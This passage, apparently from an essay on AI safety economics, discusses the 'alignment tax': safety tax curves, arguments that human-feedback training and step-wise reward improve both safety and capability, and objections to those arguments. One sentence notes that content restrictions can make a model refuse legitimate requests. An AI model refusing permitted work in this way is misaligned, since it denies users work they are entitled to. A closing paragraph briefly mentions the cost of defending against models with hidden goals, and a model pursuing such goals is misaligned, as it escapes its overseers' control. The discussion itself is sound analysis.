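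More coordination can reduce risk gradually. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing a curve for each level of risk, showing how much people must spend on safety to stay at that level as the technology advances. If we know how much the world will coordinate to spend, we can read off the resulting risk. On this view, agreeing to a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.2 lowers risk even if full safety would take a ratio of 3.

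### Safety work that pays for itself

Developers don't have to accept a competitive disadvantage when a safety method also makes their product better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that this is more common than alignment researchers used to expect. Its main example is training on human feedback, which makes models less toxic and much more useful. All the leading companies adopted it, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because they couldn't compete without it. According to the essay, rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, instead of only for the final answer, also improves both capability and resistance to misuse. The essay also cites Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which human feedback made only the larger models more capable, so testing only small models would have been misleading.

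Whether such an overhead is negative depends on the comparison. InstructGPT's ratio was far below 1 relative to plain GPT-3, but a developer who ignores safety could also use human feedback and ask raters to reward only helpfulness. A commenter on the essay raised this objection, and doubted that leaving out the preference for harmless answers would reduce capability. Against this unaligned benchmark, the ratio can't fall below 1, because its developer can copy any safety method that improves the product. Leike also noted that the comparison with GPT-3 didn't count content restrictions, which may make a model less useful by causing it to refuse legitimate requests.

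The essay's defenders replied that for some techniques the gain in capability can't be separated from the gain in safety. If so, the ratio is 1 and nobody has a reason to leave the technique out. This would be as good for safety as a negative tax, because even a careless developer would use the technique.

Evidence from reasoning models is less favourable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that researchers have reduced the loss of general ability from safety training, but a slight loss remains. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* also had a small effect on general abilities, and it takes little engineering to adopt because it needs no new algorithm or model design.

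Another commenter pointed out that useful by-products of alignment research don't show whether safe AI costs more. Alignment work could improve capability on average while the easiest powerful AI to build is still dangerous. Developers will adopt the profitable methods anyway. If they also need a reliable defence against hidden goals, and that defence doubles their compute, the profits from human feedback don't offset its cost, because a rival can earn the same profits without the defence.
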